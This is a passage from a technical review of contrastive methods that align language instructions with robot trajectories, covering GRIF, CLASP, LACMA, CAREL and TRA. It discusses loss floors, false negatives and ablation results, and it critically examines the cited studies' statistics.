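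### Negatives from the same scene

When Myers and colleagues drew negatives uniformly from the dataset, the representations often ignored the task and matched each sentence to its scene. The loss allows this because, if every trajectory in the batch comes from a different scene, an encoder that recognises only the scene can match every trajectory to its instruction and bring the loss close to zero. If n trajectories share a scene, that encoder gives all n the same similarity to a given instruction, so the correct one has a probability of at most 1/n and the loss for each of them is at least ln n. For 128 trajectories from one scene, that minimum is 4.85, and the encoder can only go below it by telling the tasks apart.

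Myers and colleagues therefore filled half of each batch of 256 with trajectories in random order and the other half with trajectories in the order in which the dataset stores them, which usually means that they come from the same scene. With this method, nobody has to label scenes or search for confusing examples. However, a trajectory from the random half is still compared mostly with trajectories from other scenes, so it benefits less. Neighbouring trajectories can also show the same task, in which case the loss pushes apart a sentence and a behaviour that match (a false negative).

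### Adapting CLIP to pairs of images

Seven thousand sentences are too few to teach an encoder what a microwave or a bell pepper looks like, so GRIF starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained in 2021 with a similar contrastive loss on images and captions from the internet. But CLIP takes one image at a time and learned to match captions to what that image shows, not to changes between images.

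The team altered only the first layer of the image encoder. In CLIP, this layer multiplies one image by a weight matrix W. They copied W, halved both copies and stacked the two images as one input, so that the layer now computes

½(W s₀ + W g).

If the two images are identical, this is exactly what CLIP would have computed from one of them. The later layers therefore receive roughly the kind of input they were trained on, and the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining.

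The alteration is only a starting point, because swapping s₀ and g leaves the sum in the formula unchanged. At first, a recording of a drawer opening therefore gets the same vector as one of the drawer closing. Fine-tuning on the labelled trajectories has to make the two copies of W differ.

### Two training stages

The first stage trains the encoders with the contrastive loss, using only the labelled trajectories. GPT-3.5 wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, which are sampled at random during training. Some are rather free, such as "Set the toadstool inside the iron cauldron" for putting a mushroom in a metal pot. In preliminary experiments, the paraphrases helped slightly with new wordings.

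The second stage freezes both encoders and trains the policy network π(a|s,z) by behaviour cloning. The task representation z can come from a trajectory's images or, if the trajectory is labelled, from its sentence. For an unlabelled trajectory, the goal image is the last frame half the time and a random earlier frame otherwise, so a single recording yields many goals.

Freezing the encoders is a precaution. If they kept learning along with the policy, they could adapt to the control task, but the image encoder could also start passing on visual details that no sentence contains. The policy would then lack those details whenever it received a sentence.

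### Results on the robot

The test used a small robot arm in a toy kitchen, with 15 instructions spread over three scenes. Each attempt lasted 60 actions, or 12 seconds. A person judged each attempt and counted it as a failure if the arm grasped and moved any object other than the one in the instruction.

Myers and colleagues compared GRIF with four other ways of using the same data:

- LCBC is plain behaviour cloning on the labelled trajectories.
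- LLfP follows LangLfP.
- The BC-Z baseline adapts a 2021 method. It trains on both kinds of data and pulls each sentence towards its own goal by cosine distance, without the contest against negatives.
- The R3M baseline trains on both kinds of data too, but takes its goal vectors from a frozen pretrained image model.

| Scene | Instructions | GRIF | BC-Z | LLfP | LCBC and R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
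| A: knife, pepper, towel, pot | 8 | 74% | 34% | 19% | 0% |
| B: mushroom, towel, spoon, pot | 3 | 87% | 33% | 27% | 0% |
| C: towel | 4 | 90% | 75% | 55% | 0% |

Scene A is the most informative because its eight instructions describe different tasks with the same four objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction could not do well on all of them. GRIF succeeded in at least 60% of trials on every instruction. BC-Z was less consistent. It did slightly better than GRIF on "put the pan on the towel" (90% to 80%) but never succeeded at "move the pan to the front". In scene C, GRIF, BC-Z and LLfP always succeeded at moving the towel to the left or to the front, but their results differed when the instruction included a landmark. For "move the towel next to the cans", GRIF succeeded in 60% of trials, BC-Z in 20% and LLfP in none.

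With ten trials per instruction in scenes A and B and five in scene C, the score for any one instruction is a rough estimate. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. GRIF's lead over every baseline was statistically significant on 8 of the 15 instructions.

It is also unclear how new the instructions were. The paper calls all 15 unseen, but a later article by Myers and colleagues describes some as well represented in the training data and others as new recombinations of familiar parts. Only one scene had a new combination of objects.

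None of the baselines used CLIP, so the table can't separate the effect of the contrastive loss from the effect of better pretraining.

### What each part contributed

The ablations address that, though only in scene A.

| Version of GRIF | Success in scene A |
|---|---|
| Full version, encoders frozen in the second stage | 74% |
| Alignment and policy trained jointly | 71% |
| Labelled trajectories only | 48% |
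| Sentence aligned with the goal image alone | 41% |
| No contrastive loss | 41% |
| No CLIP | 8% |

The version without a contrastive loss differs from the full version in two ways, because its encoders also learned along with the policy. The jointly trained version is a fairer comparison, since its image encoder kept learning too. The gap between its 71% and the 41% without the loss is good evidence that the loss helps. Freezing the image encoder made no clear difference, so the feared reliance on visual details did not appear, at least while the contrastive loss was active.

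The paper contradicts itself about the effect of removing the start image. It states that aligning sentences with the goal image alone "fails almost completely", but its table gives that version 41% and the version without CLIP 8%. Two swapped column headings would explain this. Whether the correct figure is 41% or 8%, removing the start image lowers the score by at least 33 percentage points, so the results still support aligning sentences with changes in the scene.

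It is unclear whether the contrastive loss helps without CLIP. LLfP, which had neither, scored 19% in the same scene. If the headings are right, adding the loss without CLIP lowered the score, perhaps because 7,000 sentences were too few to train good encoders from a weaker start. The loss more than doubled the score if the headings are swapped.

Training GRIF on labelled trajectories alone cut its success rate from 74% to 48%. Myers and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to clumsier manipulation. This version of GRIF saw the same 7,000 trajectories as LCBC, so its result does not support their conclusion, drawn from LCBC's failure, that a policy needs unlabelled trajectories to succeed at all on new instructions. CLIP, the contrastive loss and practice at reaching goal images could each explain why it did better than LCBC.

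### The retrieval test

In the team's retrieval test, a sentence counts as a hit if its own pair of images is among the five most similar in a batch of 256. They repeated the test with encoders trained on fewer annotations.

| Annotated trajectories | Own images among the top five |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 86% |
| 5,000 | 81% |
| 3,000 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 52% |

With only 3,000 annotations, GRIF did better than the versions without CLIP or without the start image did with all 7,000, so good pretraining can reduce the number of annotations needed.

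An encoder could score up to 47% on average by recognising the environment and then guessing. The dataset covers 24 environments, and this encoder would average at most five hits for each one, or 120 in a batch of 256. The encoder trained on 1,000 annotations scores barely above 47%, while the one trained on 7,000 scores far above it. Recognising the objects on the table would also help, because they vary within an environment, so even 86% does not show that the encoder has captured what moved. The lower score without a start image is better evidence that it has.

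Good retrieval does not guarantee good control either. The first training stage uses only labelled trajectories, so the version of GRIF trained on labelled data alone had its encoders trained in the same way and on the same sentences as the full version. Its retrieval should therefore be equally good, but the robot succeeded 48% of the time with it, compared with 74% with the full version.

Myers and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in their trials. Sometimes a policy attempted the wrong task, or finished the right one and then started another. Other times it reached for the right object but missed the grasp or let go too early. Retrieval can help predict only the first kind of failure.

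### Instructions about manner

Myers and colleagues give "pour the water slowly" as an instruction that GRIF handles poorly. The function h takes only the starting image s₀ and the goal image g as inputs. A slow pour and a fast one can begin and end with the same two images, in which case h(s₀, g) is the same vector for both, however long the model is trained. The alignment therefore can't match the word "slowly" to anything in the image representation.

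Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, measured how much this kind of alignment misses. They took 27,271 episodes from BridgeData V2, the dataset family that GRIF used, and trained classifiers to predict which of 17 verbs the instruction contained. The classifiers received the first and last frames, the arm's movements, or both. Adding the frames to the movements gave 0.282 more bits of information about the verb, while adding the movements to the frames gave only 0.059. Most of that 0.059 bits came from "move" and "put", which can leave similar scenes behind. For "fold", the movements added nothing, since a folded cloth is visible in the last frame.

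In this dataset, two images capture most of what the verb conveys, partly because the tasks are short and take place on a tabletop. The measurement also covers only verbs, and in GRIF's example the adverb describes how the action is done.

The same study trains a robot's movement codes to retain this information. A tokenizer, which compresses short stretches of movement into discrete codes, normally learns only to reproduce the movement. The study's tokenizer, SALT, is also trained to produce codes from which a frozen vision-language model can write out the instruction. This aligns language with the whole movement and needs no negatives. A small VLA using SALT succeeded in 71.9% of simulated trials, compared with 42.7% when the same tokenizer was trained only to reproduce movements. But the four test tasks involve different objects, so a policy could often identify the task from the scene.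 The gain may therefore come more from better movements than from better use of the instruction.

### What later work kept and dropped

*DecisionNCE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later aligned sentences with changes using a different encoder from GRIF's. It trained image and sentence encoders on videos of people in kitchens. One version encodes the start and end frames separately, subtracts the first vector from the second and compares the difference with the sentence. Reversing a clip reverses the vector, so opening and closing a microwave point in opposite directions even before training, whereas GRIF's altered CLIP had to learn this. When a planner used these similarities as its only reward in a simulated kitchen, it succeeded 12.2% of the time. An alternative that compares each frame with the sentence separately, and rewards a rise in similarity from start to end, reached 10.1%. LIV,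 an earlier method that aligns sentences with final frames, reached 5.4%. All three rates are low, and LIV differs in other respects, so these results only modestly support using changes.

Some of GRIF's team later dropped the start image. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept an InfoNCE loss for sentences but paired each sentence with the goal image alone, and added a second loss that links earlier and later states. Their "GRIF" baseline is this method without the second loss, so its poor scores on instructions with several steps are weak evidence about the original version, which used a start image. By then BridgeData V2 had 72,000 language annotations for its more than 50,000 trajectories, so the shortage of labels that had motivated GRIF was largely over for that dataset.

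Contrastive losses have other uses too. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, use a two-way InfoNCE loss to train a separate scoring model. Their robot writes a short description of its next step before it moves. The scoring model rates how well each description fits the image and the movement, and the best and worst of several attempts become training examples for the part that writes the descriptions. The results were comparable to those of ordinary supervised training. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a contrastive loss in the VLA's own training, but this loss aligns the model's internal vectors with the position of the robot's body and does not involve the instruction.

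Mainstream VLAs have no such loss between sentences and trajectories. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. As *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the model divides each dimension of movement into bins, treats the bins as words and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does. π0 predicts continuous movements instead. Both models are closer to LangLfP than to GRIF, but they use far more data and start from a much stronger model.

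Goal images have nevertheless returned as an extra input. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train Physical Intelligence's model to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions, given the camera images and a detailed prompt. In a quarter of the training examples, the prompt includes images of how the scene should look a little later. When the robot is running, a separate image generator can produce these images from the instruction and the current scene. GRIF gave an instruction and a goal the same vector, whereas this system turns the instruction into an image of the goal. The images improved performance on unusual requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

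The π0.7 prompt can also partly express "slowly". It can include the number of time steps the whole episode should take, rounded to the nearest 500, and the model learned what these numbers mean from recordings of different lengths. An operator can therefore request a slower episode, but cannot use this setting to tell the robot to hurry to the sink and then pour slowly.

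## Letting one instruction match many behaviours: CLASP

GRIF's contrastive loss treats only one trajectory in the batch as correct for each sentence, but most instructions fit more than one. "Push the red block to the left" fits every recording in which the red block ends up further left, whether the arm pushed it straight there or went around a blue block first. Each of those recordings may also fit "separate the red and green blocks". The relation between sentences and trajectories is therefore many-to-many, but the standard loss treats every pair except the recorded ones as a mismatch, so some good matches become false negatives.

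### Eight copies of one sentence

Suppose that 8 of the 256 trajectories in a batch have the label "push the red block to the left". The sentence encoder produces the same vector for all eight copies, so each copy gives the same probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the trajectories. The loss counts trajectory 1 as the right answer for copy 1, trajectory 2 for copy 2, and so on. The average loss over the eight copies is

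−(1/8)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₈).

These eight probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average is lowest when each is 1/8, where it equals ln 8, or about 2.08. The minimum is the same when the encoders are given the trajectory and must pick its sentence, because each trajectory is equally similar to all eight copies. Even perfect encoders therefore have a loss of 2.08 on these trajectories. This loss would be easy to miss, since it adds only 0.065 to the average over the whole batch.

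For copy 1, the loss pushes the other seven trajectories away from a sentence that describes them correctly. At the floor, with GRIF's temperature τ still set to 0.1, each push has a strength of 1.25. But each trajectory is also the correct match for one copy, which pulls it closer with a strength of 8.75 and cancels the seven pushes from the other copies. Exact copies therefore leave the best solution where it should be.

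Paraphrases can do more damage. If eight annotators word the instruction differently, the encoders can get the training loss below ln 8 by memorising that "shove" goes with one recording and "slide" with another, but this is useless for new recordings.

Removing negatives altogether can hurt performance. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), removing negatives from other episodes cut average success in simulation from 56% to 27%. Repeated labels were also a problem in the study's real-robot experiments. Annotators often wrote "do nothing" when they couldn't tell what the robot was doing, and these episodes could dominate the negatives, so the researchers filtered them out.

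### How CLASP works

Rana, Melnik and Sünderhauf (2023) proposed CLASP in *Contrastive Language, Action, and State Pre-training for Robot Learning* to handle the many-to-many relation between instructions and behaviours. They trained it on Language-Table, a dataset in which a robot arm pushes eight plastic blocks around a board. CLASP's trajectory encoder receives every image and movement, whereas GRIF's receives only two images, so in principle CLASP's could tell a slow push from a fast one. Training on each sentence-trajectory pair has five steps.

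1. Encode. One encoder processes the sentence and another the trajectory. Each outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of 512 dimensions, which describe a cloud of possible vectors.
2. Sample. The system draws one vector from each cloud, z = μ + ε ⊙ σ. Here ε is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element.
3. Align. A two-way InfoNCE loss like GRIF's compares the sampled vectors, using inner products where GRIF uses cosines.
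4. Caption. A small network converts the trajectory's vector into ten input vectors for GPT-2, an older language model whose weights stay fixed. Training rewards GPT-2's output for matching the recorded instruction.
5. Reconstruct. A policy network receives the sentence's vector and the current state, and learns to predict the recorded actions by minimising the squared error.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses from the last three steps. This training is meant to make the cloud for a loose command wide enough to cover many suitable trajectories.

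### Results, perhaps on 15 examples

Rana and colleagues compared CLASP with a version that outputs single vectors instead of clouds.

| Test on new data | Single vectors | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the sentence for a trajectory, top 1 | 40.0% | 73.3% |
| Finding the sentence for a trajectory, top 5 | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Finding the trajectory for a sentence, top 1 | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Finding the trajectory for a sentence, top 5 | 100% | 100% |
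| Writing a correct caption | 40.0% | 46.6% |

Distributional embeddings made it easier to find the right sentence for a trajectory but harder to find the right trajectory for a sentence. Rana and colleagues suggest that these embeddings cover a broader range of behaviours, which makes it harder to single one out, and they call for further investigation.

The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, but every score in the table is a multiple of 1/15, allowing for rounding. If there were 15 examples, using clouds retrieved the right sentence 11 times instead of 6, and the right trajectory 10 times instead of 13. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.14 and 0.39 for these differences, so chance could explain both. The captioning gain would be a single example. With 15 examples, random guessing would put the right answer in the top five a third of the time, compared with about 2%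 in GRIF's batches of 256.

Because many captions can be correct for one trajectory, Rana and colleagues judged the generated captions by eye. A baseline without the shared representation scored 26.6%. Many of CLASP's mistakes involved confusing similar objects, such as a yellow pentagon and a yellow star. They attribute this to the frozen CLIP image encoder, a problem that encoding captions and behaviours as distributions would not fix.

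In the last test, on exploration, the team counted a generated trajectory as useful if it rearranged the blocks and kept them on the board. Random movements were useful 27.7% of the time, and movements generated from a sentence were useful 60.0% of the time. The rate reached 87.7% with a separate model that proposes task vectors suited to the current state, without any sentence. This suggests that CLASP learned what sensible pushing looks like. But a trajectory could count as useful even if it moved the wrong block, so these rates are weak evidence of instruction following. The team also didn't test a version with single vectors, so we can't tell whether the clouds helped.

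### Why random vectors do not remove the floor

With clouds, the eight copies of "push the red block to the left" have different vectors, because each gets its own noise. But the noise is unrelated to which trajectory is paired with which copy, so a copy whose vector lands near trajectory 3 is no more likely than the others to be paired with it. Each copy's probabilities for the eight trajectories still add up to at most 1, and each trajectory is equally likely to be the one counted as correct. The expected loss is therefore still at least ln 8.

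Noise tends to raise the alignment loss. When similarity is measured by inner products, the loss is a convex function of each vector, so its average over noisy samples is at least as high as its value at the means. Training on the alignment loss alone would therefore tend to shrink the variances to zero, turning the distributions back into points.

*Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on images and captions, guarded against this by adding a penalty that keeps the variances from collapsing and by averaging over many samples from each cloud. Its loss barely penalises poor samples as long as at least one fits, so a wide cloud can lower the loss. The loss also evaluates each pair separately, so eight images can all match a caption with probability near 1 if the labels list them as matches.

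CLASP has no such penalty and draws one sample at a time. Rana and colleagues don't report the variances it learned, so its distributions may have been very narrow. If the improvement in finding sentences is real, it may simply be because the sampling noise made the training pairs harder to memorise.

### Counting equivalent sentences as matches

A more direct remedy is to tell the loss which other pairs also match. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the usual formula, which Khosla and colleagues introduced as supervised contrastive learning. If P is the set of trajectories that fit a sentence, the loss for that sentence is

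−(1/|P|) Σ_{j∈P} ln p_j.

If a batch contains eight exact copies, this expression is the same as before, so grouping them changes nothing. Grouping does help with eight paraphrases, because the encoders can no longer lower the loss by matching each wording to its own recording.

The loss still can't go below ln 8, but this no longer indicates an error. *CLASS* (Lee, Kang et al., 2025) proves that a loss of this kind equals the mismatch between the predicted and target probabilities (the KL divergence) plus the entropy of the targets. With eight equal targets, that entropy is ln 8, a constant that doesn't affect training.

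Another option is to remove likely false negatives from the denominator, so that each of the eight trajectories is contrasted only with the 248 that have other labels. The loss can then approach zero. *RzenEmbed* (2025), a general retrieval model, removes a negative when its similarity to the true match exceeds a threshold.

That threshold is hard to choose. In a study of sound recordings, *Fusion Embedding* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.976 between "a woman gives a speech" and "a man gives a speech", and concluded that a threshold should be about 0.98 or higher. In robotics, confusing those two captions would be like treating "push the red block left" and "push the green block left" as the same instruction. *Rethinking Text-Based Image Retrieval in Specific Domain* (2026) notes that thresholds work poorly in specialised collections where all the texts are alike, and instructions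 for eight blocks on a board are alike too.

*CounterAlign* (2026) uses two thresholds on robot data. It treats instructions above the upper one as near-matches and those between the two as difficult negatives. *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) avoids thresholds by creating equivalent instructions, either by substituting synonyms or by translating an instruction into another language and back. This adds correct matches but does not identify other recordings that fit the original instruction.

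### Grouping by type of action

*ConLA* (Dai, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests a multi-positive loss on videos of behaviour. Its encoder compares two frames and produces a code for the action between them. The loss pulls together the codes of clips that show the same type of action. Something-Something V2, which has 220,847 clips of people handling everyday objects, comes with 174 such types. For the robot dataset BridgeData V2, the team sorted the instructions into 80 types. A policy first learns to predict the codes from an image and an instruction, then learns real robot movements from a small number of trajectories.

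After pretraining on the human videos, the policy succeeded in 52.1% of simulated trials without the contrastive loss and 58.4% with it. Adding a further loss, which uses reversed clips to separate movement from appearance, raised the success rate to 64.6%. A policy pretrained on real robot actions scored 63.5%.

Each of the four tasks had 24 trials, so these percentages correspond to 50, 56, 62 and 61 successes out of 96. Grouping adds six successes, and the full method leads real robot data by one. The full method's gain of 12 successes is more convincing, but only half of it comes from the multi-positive loss.

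Broad groups also discard distinctions that matter for following instructions. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) uses only 12 types, including "insert-remove" and "stack-unstack", and excludes clips that fit none of them from the contrastive loss. These types may be good enough for learning how hands move, but an encoder trained on them to match instructions would learn to treat "stack the cups" and "unstack the cups" as the same.

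### Soft targets

Two behaviours can also match partially. In *Language-Grounded Decoupled Action Representation for Robotic Manipulation*, Weng, Wu and colleagues (2026) score each pair of robot movements by whether the two share a direction, a rotation and a gripper state. If the three count equally, two movements that differ only in rotation score 2/3, and the loss pulls them together with that weight.

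Their system averaged 93.6% on LIBERO, compared with 75.5% for a version without these soft targets. According to the paper's text, that version went back to all-or-nothing targets, but the table's caption suggests it had no contrastive loss at all, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from soft targets.

*Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* gives a clearer comparison. On RoboCasa, the policy scored 65.7% without a contrastive loss and 67.3% with ordinary InfoNCE. Soft targets based on the position of the robot's body raised this to 69.7%, but targets based on its next actions gave only 66.7% to 66.8%. The paper suggests this is because several next actions can be right in the same situation, which makes the distance between two recorded actions an unreliable measure of similarity. Soft targets may bring back the many-to-many problem if the similarity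 measure doesn't account for it.

Lee and colleagues had more success with longer sequences of actions. They compared stretches of 16 actions, allowing for differences in timing, and treated the most similar 1% to 2.5% of pairs as matches. They gave more similar matches more weight. Giving all matches equal weight clearly lowered success on the task they tested, and a looser cutoff let in more false matches. In simulations where the camera moved or the objects changed colour, policies pretrained this way averaged 85%, compared with 57% for the best alternative.

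However, similar movements do not always correspond to equivalent instructions. Pushing a red block left and pushing a green block left may involve nearly identical movements, while two ways of pushing the red block left may look quite different. Lee and colleagues' method trains only the vision encoder, so their results do not show whether such targets help match sentences to trajectories.

### Simplifying the sentences

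Warner, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *MoCHA*, change the captions of human movement recordings instead of the loss. For example, three people described the same walk as nervous, scared and frightened, although the recording contains only joint positions. A language model removes such additions and reduces each caption to a form like "walk forward". Many paraphrases then become identical or nearly identical, and training uses both the original and the simplified captions.

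The model's first choice was the right movement for 13.9% of captions on one dataset, up from 10.8%, and for 24.3% on a smaller one, up from 14.0%. The first gain is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 12.6% for what appears to be the same experiment. The test captions were also simplified, so a robot using this method would have to simplify each request before acting on it.

Adding paraphrases instead lowered the share of correct first choices to 10.1% and 11.5%, although the right movement appeared in the top ten more often. Warner and colleagues argue that paraphrases keep the invented details and only vary the wording. Simplification also has a risk, because if it removes "slowly" from an instruction, the encoder can no longer learn what the word means.

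### Generating behaviour instead of matching it

A generative policy avoids false negatives because it is never trained to choose one trajectory from a batch. The eight recordings are all samples from the distribution π(a|s,ℓ), and the policy can learn to produce all of them. In VLAs such as π0.5, different starting noise can lead to different valid movements.

CLASP's policy network can't properly learn several behaviours for one instruction, because it minimises squared error. If half the recordings go left around an obstacle and half go right, the prediction with the lowest error is the average, which goes straight into the obstacle. The noise in the sentence's vector doesn't help, since it is unrelated to the route in the recording. CLASP's captioning step is better suited to handling several valid outputs, since a language model can give several captions a high probability.

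*APT* (2026) separates learning which actions are possible from learning which ones follow the instruction. It first trains its action module on half the data without language, to model the range of actions that fit a scene. It then trains on the full data with instructions, which should make some of these actions more likely than others.

Generative training doesn't directly penalise a policy for giving two different instructions the same representation, so the policy can still use the vision shortcut. Contrastive training was partly meant to fix this problem.

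## Instructions with several steps: LACMA and TRA

Most of the policies described so far receive one vector for the whole instruction, and it stays the same throughout the task. This is enough for "put the towel next to the microwave", but longer requests cause two problems.

An agent following an instruction with several steps may not be able to tell from the current image how far it has got. If the instruction is "take the mushroom out of the drawer, then put it back", the scene looks the same before the first step and after the second. A policy π(a|s,z) that takes only the current image s and a fixed vector z as input must give the same action probabilities at both moments, so it cannot reliably both start the task and stop at the end.

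The steps may also never have occurred together in training. An agent might have many recordings of drawers opening and many of a hand taking a mushroom from an open drawer, but none that show both. If it is told to "open the drawer, and then take the mushroom out", it starts with a closed drawer and the goal of removing the mushroom, a combination that never appeared in its training data.

CALVIN's chains of five instructions largely avoid both problems, because the test program gives the agent each instruction only after it has completed the previous one.

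### LACMA: matching each moment to a step

*LACMA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the first problem in ALFRED's simulated homes. Each ALFRED task has an overall goal, such as putting a hot slice of potato on the counter, and a written instruction for each step. The agent receives all of this text at once, along with its camera images and past actions, and has to work out which step it is on.

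Yang and colleagues retrained the Episodic Transformer (E.T.), a 2021 agent, and found that it often did not need the step instructions. On new tasks in rooms it had trained in, it completed 34.7% when given the overall goal and the step instructions, and 22.0% when given the goal alone. In new rooms it completed only 3.5%, even with both.

LACMA keeps E.T.'s design and adds a contrastive loss. At each moment t, the network computes a hidden vector z_t, which it uses to predict the next action. It also computes a vector w_n for each step instruction. The loss is

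L = −Σ_t log [ e^(⟨z_t, w_pos(t)⟩/τ) / Σ_n e^(⟨z_t, w_n⟩/τ) ],

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, τ is the temperature and pos(t) is the step that the dataset assigns to moment t. This is InfoNCE in one direction, applied at every moment instead of once per trajectory. The sum over n includes the correct step, the other steps of the same task, and steps from other tasks.

Negatives from the same task serve the same purpose as same-scene negatives in GRIF, since "walk to the fridge" and "open the fridge" come from the same kitchen. Some negatives from other tasks are probably false negatives, because many household tasks share nearly identical steps.

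Since z_t also depends on earlier images and actions, LACMA could in principle distinguish a mushroom that has yet to leave the drawer from one that has already been put back. But someone must write out the steps of every task, and the training recordings must show where each step begins and ends.

### Meta-actions

Even a single step doesn't correspond directly to the agent's 12 basic actions. In the paper's example, "take a half step left" requires the agent to turn left, move ahead, turn right and move ahead again. Yang and colleagues therefore defined ten "meta-actions", common patterns of basic actions. Step Left, for instance, is a left turn, up to three moves ahead and a right turn.

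A program finds the shortest series of meta-actions that accounts for each recording. Suppose the agent turns left, moves ahead twice, turns right and moves ahead three times. The program describes this as "Step Left, Move Forward", which is shorter than "Turn Left, Move Forward, Turn Right, Move Forward". On average, this reduces about 50 actions to about 10 meta-actions.

A single meta-action, called Interaction, covers picking objects up, putting them down, opening, closing and slicing them, and switching them on or off. The scheme therefore mainly helps with instructions about moving around.

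LACMA first learns to predict the program's meta-actions, then learns to predict basic actions using its own predicted meta-actions. Both stages use the contrastive loss.

| Version | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 34.7% | 3.5% |
| Contrastive loss only | 35.4% | 5.0% |
| Meta-actions only | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Both, but the second stage trains on the program's meta-actions | 24.7% | 1.6% |
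| Both, as in LACMA | 36.9% | 8.2% |

With 821 validation tasks in new rooms, these percentages correspond to about 29 successes for E.T., 41 with the contrastive loss and 67 for LACMA. Chance could explain the first gain, but hardly the second. Meta-actions without the contrastive loss made results slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network then predicted the meta-actions from the images alone, and that its mistakes carried over to the basic actions. The fourth version did worst, probably because it learned to rely on correct meta-actions, which it doesn't have during a test.

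On ALFRED's separate test set, LACMA raised success in new rooms from 4.7% to 9.2%, which is still low. Small errors add up quickly in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right two-thirds of the time will finish only about 9% of six-step tasks. A simple recovery rule, which sends the agent back to the preceding navigation step when an interaction fails, raised LACMA's validation score in new rooms from 8.2% to 10.2%.

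LACMA depends on the step instructions, since its success fell to zero without them, even in familiar rooms. This is partly a weakness, because the input still included the overall goal, and a capable agent should be able to complete some tasks from that alone. Yang and colleagues also altered the instructions and measured how much the agents' output changed in response. LACMA scored 79.1% in new rooms and E.T. scored 47.7%, but the paper doesn't describe the alterations, so it is unclear whether the new actions were correct.

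The team also trained a small probe to pick out the current step's instruction from the agent's hidden vector. With 100 candidates in new rooms, it was right 87.9% of the time for E.T. and 91.2% for LACMA. E.T.'s hidden vectors therefore contained good information about the current step, although E.T. completed very few tasks there. With 5,000 candidates, the gap widened, with the probe right 28.2% of the time for E.T. and 46.4% for LACMA. For LACMA, the right instruction was among the top five 94.3% of the time, which suggests that many of the remaining errors involved nearly identical instructions.

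### CAREL: crossing off finished steps

*CAREL* (Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues, 2024) tracks progress without recordings divided into steps. It trains an agent with reinforcement learning in BabyAI, a simple grid world with instructions such as "go to the red box, then go to the blue key". It adds a contrastive loss that compares instructions with episodes, as wholes and in parts as small as single words and observations. This loss uses only successful episodes, because a failed attempt may not match its instruction.

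The similarities also serve as a rough measure of progress. A program splits the instruction at "and" and "then" and compares each part with the episode so far. If a part's similarity reaches twice its running average and the required order allows that step, the program may blank out the part so that the policy sees only what remains. It rarely does so early in training, when the similarities are unreliable, but the probability of doing so rises to about 76% by the end.

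Adding CAREL to the standard BabyAI agent raised its success from 76% to 93% on sequences of places to visit, and from 62% to 97% on opening doors in order. Both agents had the same amount of experience in each comparison, but each used only two random seeds. Blanking out finished steps improved on the contrastive loss alone. However, similarity may jump only because the agent has come across the red box. If the program then blanks out that step, the agent loses an instruction it still needs.

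### TRA: linking states to what follows them

Temporal Representation Alignment (TRA), from Myers and colleagues, addresses the second problem, steps that no recording joins. TRA has an encoder φ for the current state, an encoder ψ for future states and goals, and an encoder ξ for instructions. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- Behaviour cloning: −log π(a|s, ξ(ℓ)) − log π(a|s, ψ(s⁺)), where s⁺ is a later state from the same recording.
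- Time alignment: an InfoNCE loss that matches φ(s) with ψ(s⁺).
- Task alignment: an InfoNCE loss that matches ψ(g), the vector for the recording's final state g, with ξ(ℓ).

The two alignment losses work in both directions and use inner products to measure similarity. The gap between s and s⁺ varies randomly during training. On the robot data, it averages about 20 steps, or four seconds, but is shorter when the recording ends first.

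The paper's title refers to "successor features", a concept from reinforcement learning that describes a state by what tends to follow it. If x(s) is a list of a state's features, its successor features are the expected value of

x(s₁) + γx(s₂) + γ²x(s₃) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to the near future. Suppose the only feature is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5. A state in which the drawer is about to open, and will stay open, has the value 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. One step earlier, the value is 1. If the drawer will never open, it is 0. All three states may show a closed drawer, but their successor features differ.

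TRA's time alignment loss learns a ratio instead of computing this sum directly. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* that, at the loss's optimum, e^(φ(s)·ψ(s⁺)) is proportional to how many times more often s⁺ follows s than it appears in the data as a whole, with near futures again counting more. If open drawers make up 10% of all frames but 40% of the frames that follow a hand on the handle, this ratio is 4.

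### Two steps without a plan

Suppose one recording starts with a closed drawer and ends with it open. Another starts with an open drawer and ends with the mushroom on the table. The robot now faces a closed drawer and has to get the mushroom out.

| Camera image | Goal vector | In the training data? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed | ψ(drawer open) | Yes, first recording | Open the drawer |
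| Drawer open | ψ(mushroom out) | Yes, second recording | Take out the mushroom |
| Drawer closed | ψ(mushroom out) | No | Open the drawer, if the two goal vectors are similar |

The time alignment loss pulls ψ(drawer open) towards the state vectors near the end of the first recording, and ψ(mushroom out) towards those at the start of the second. The drawer is open in both sets of states, so both goal vectors end up near φ(drawer open), and therefore near each other.

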